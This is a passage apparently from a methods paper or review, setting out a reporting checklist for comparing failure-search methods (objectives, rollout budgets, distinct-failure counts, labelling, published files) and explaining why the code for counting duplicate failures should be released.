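| What each search optimises | Predicted chance of failure; distance between scenes |
| Runs and budget | One run per method from each set; 200 rollouts per run, including reruns |
| Main result | Distinct failures per run, with an interval, and a plot against rollouts |
| Other results | Raw count; linking distances at which the ranking changes |
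| Labelling | Hours spent; number of labellers; whether they knew the method |
| Published files | Every failure with its scene and trajectory; code for the counting rule |

The code matters because a description in words can be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues call a violation a duplicate if another one matches it. Taken literally, this would make two matching violations duplicates of each other, and neither would count. Their software presumably keeps one of them, and anyone with the code can check.
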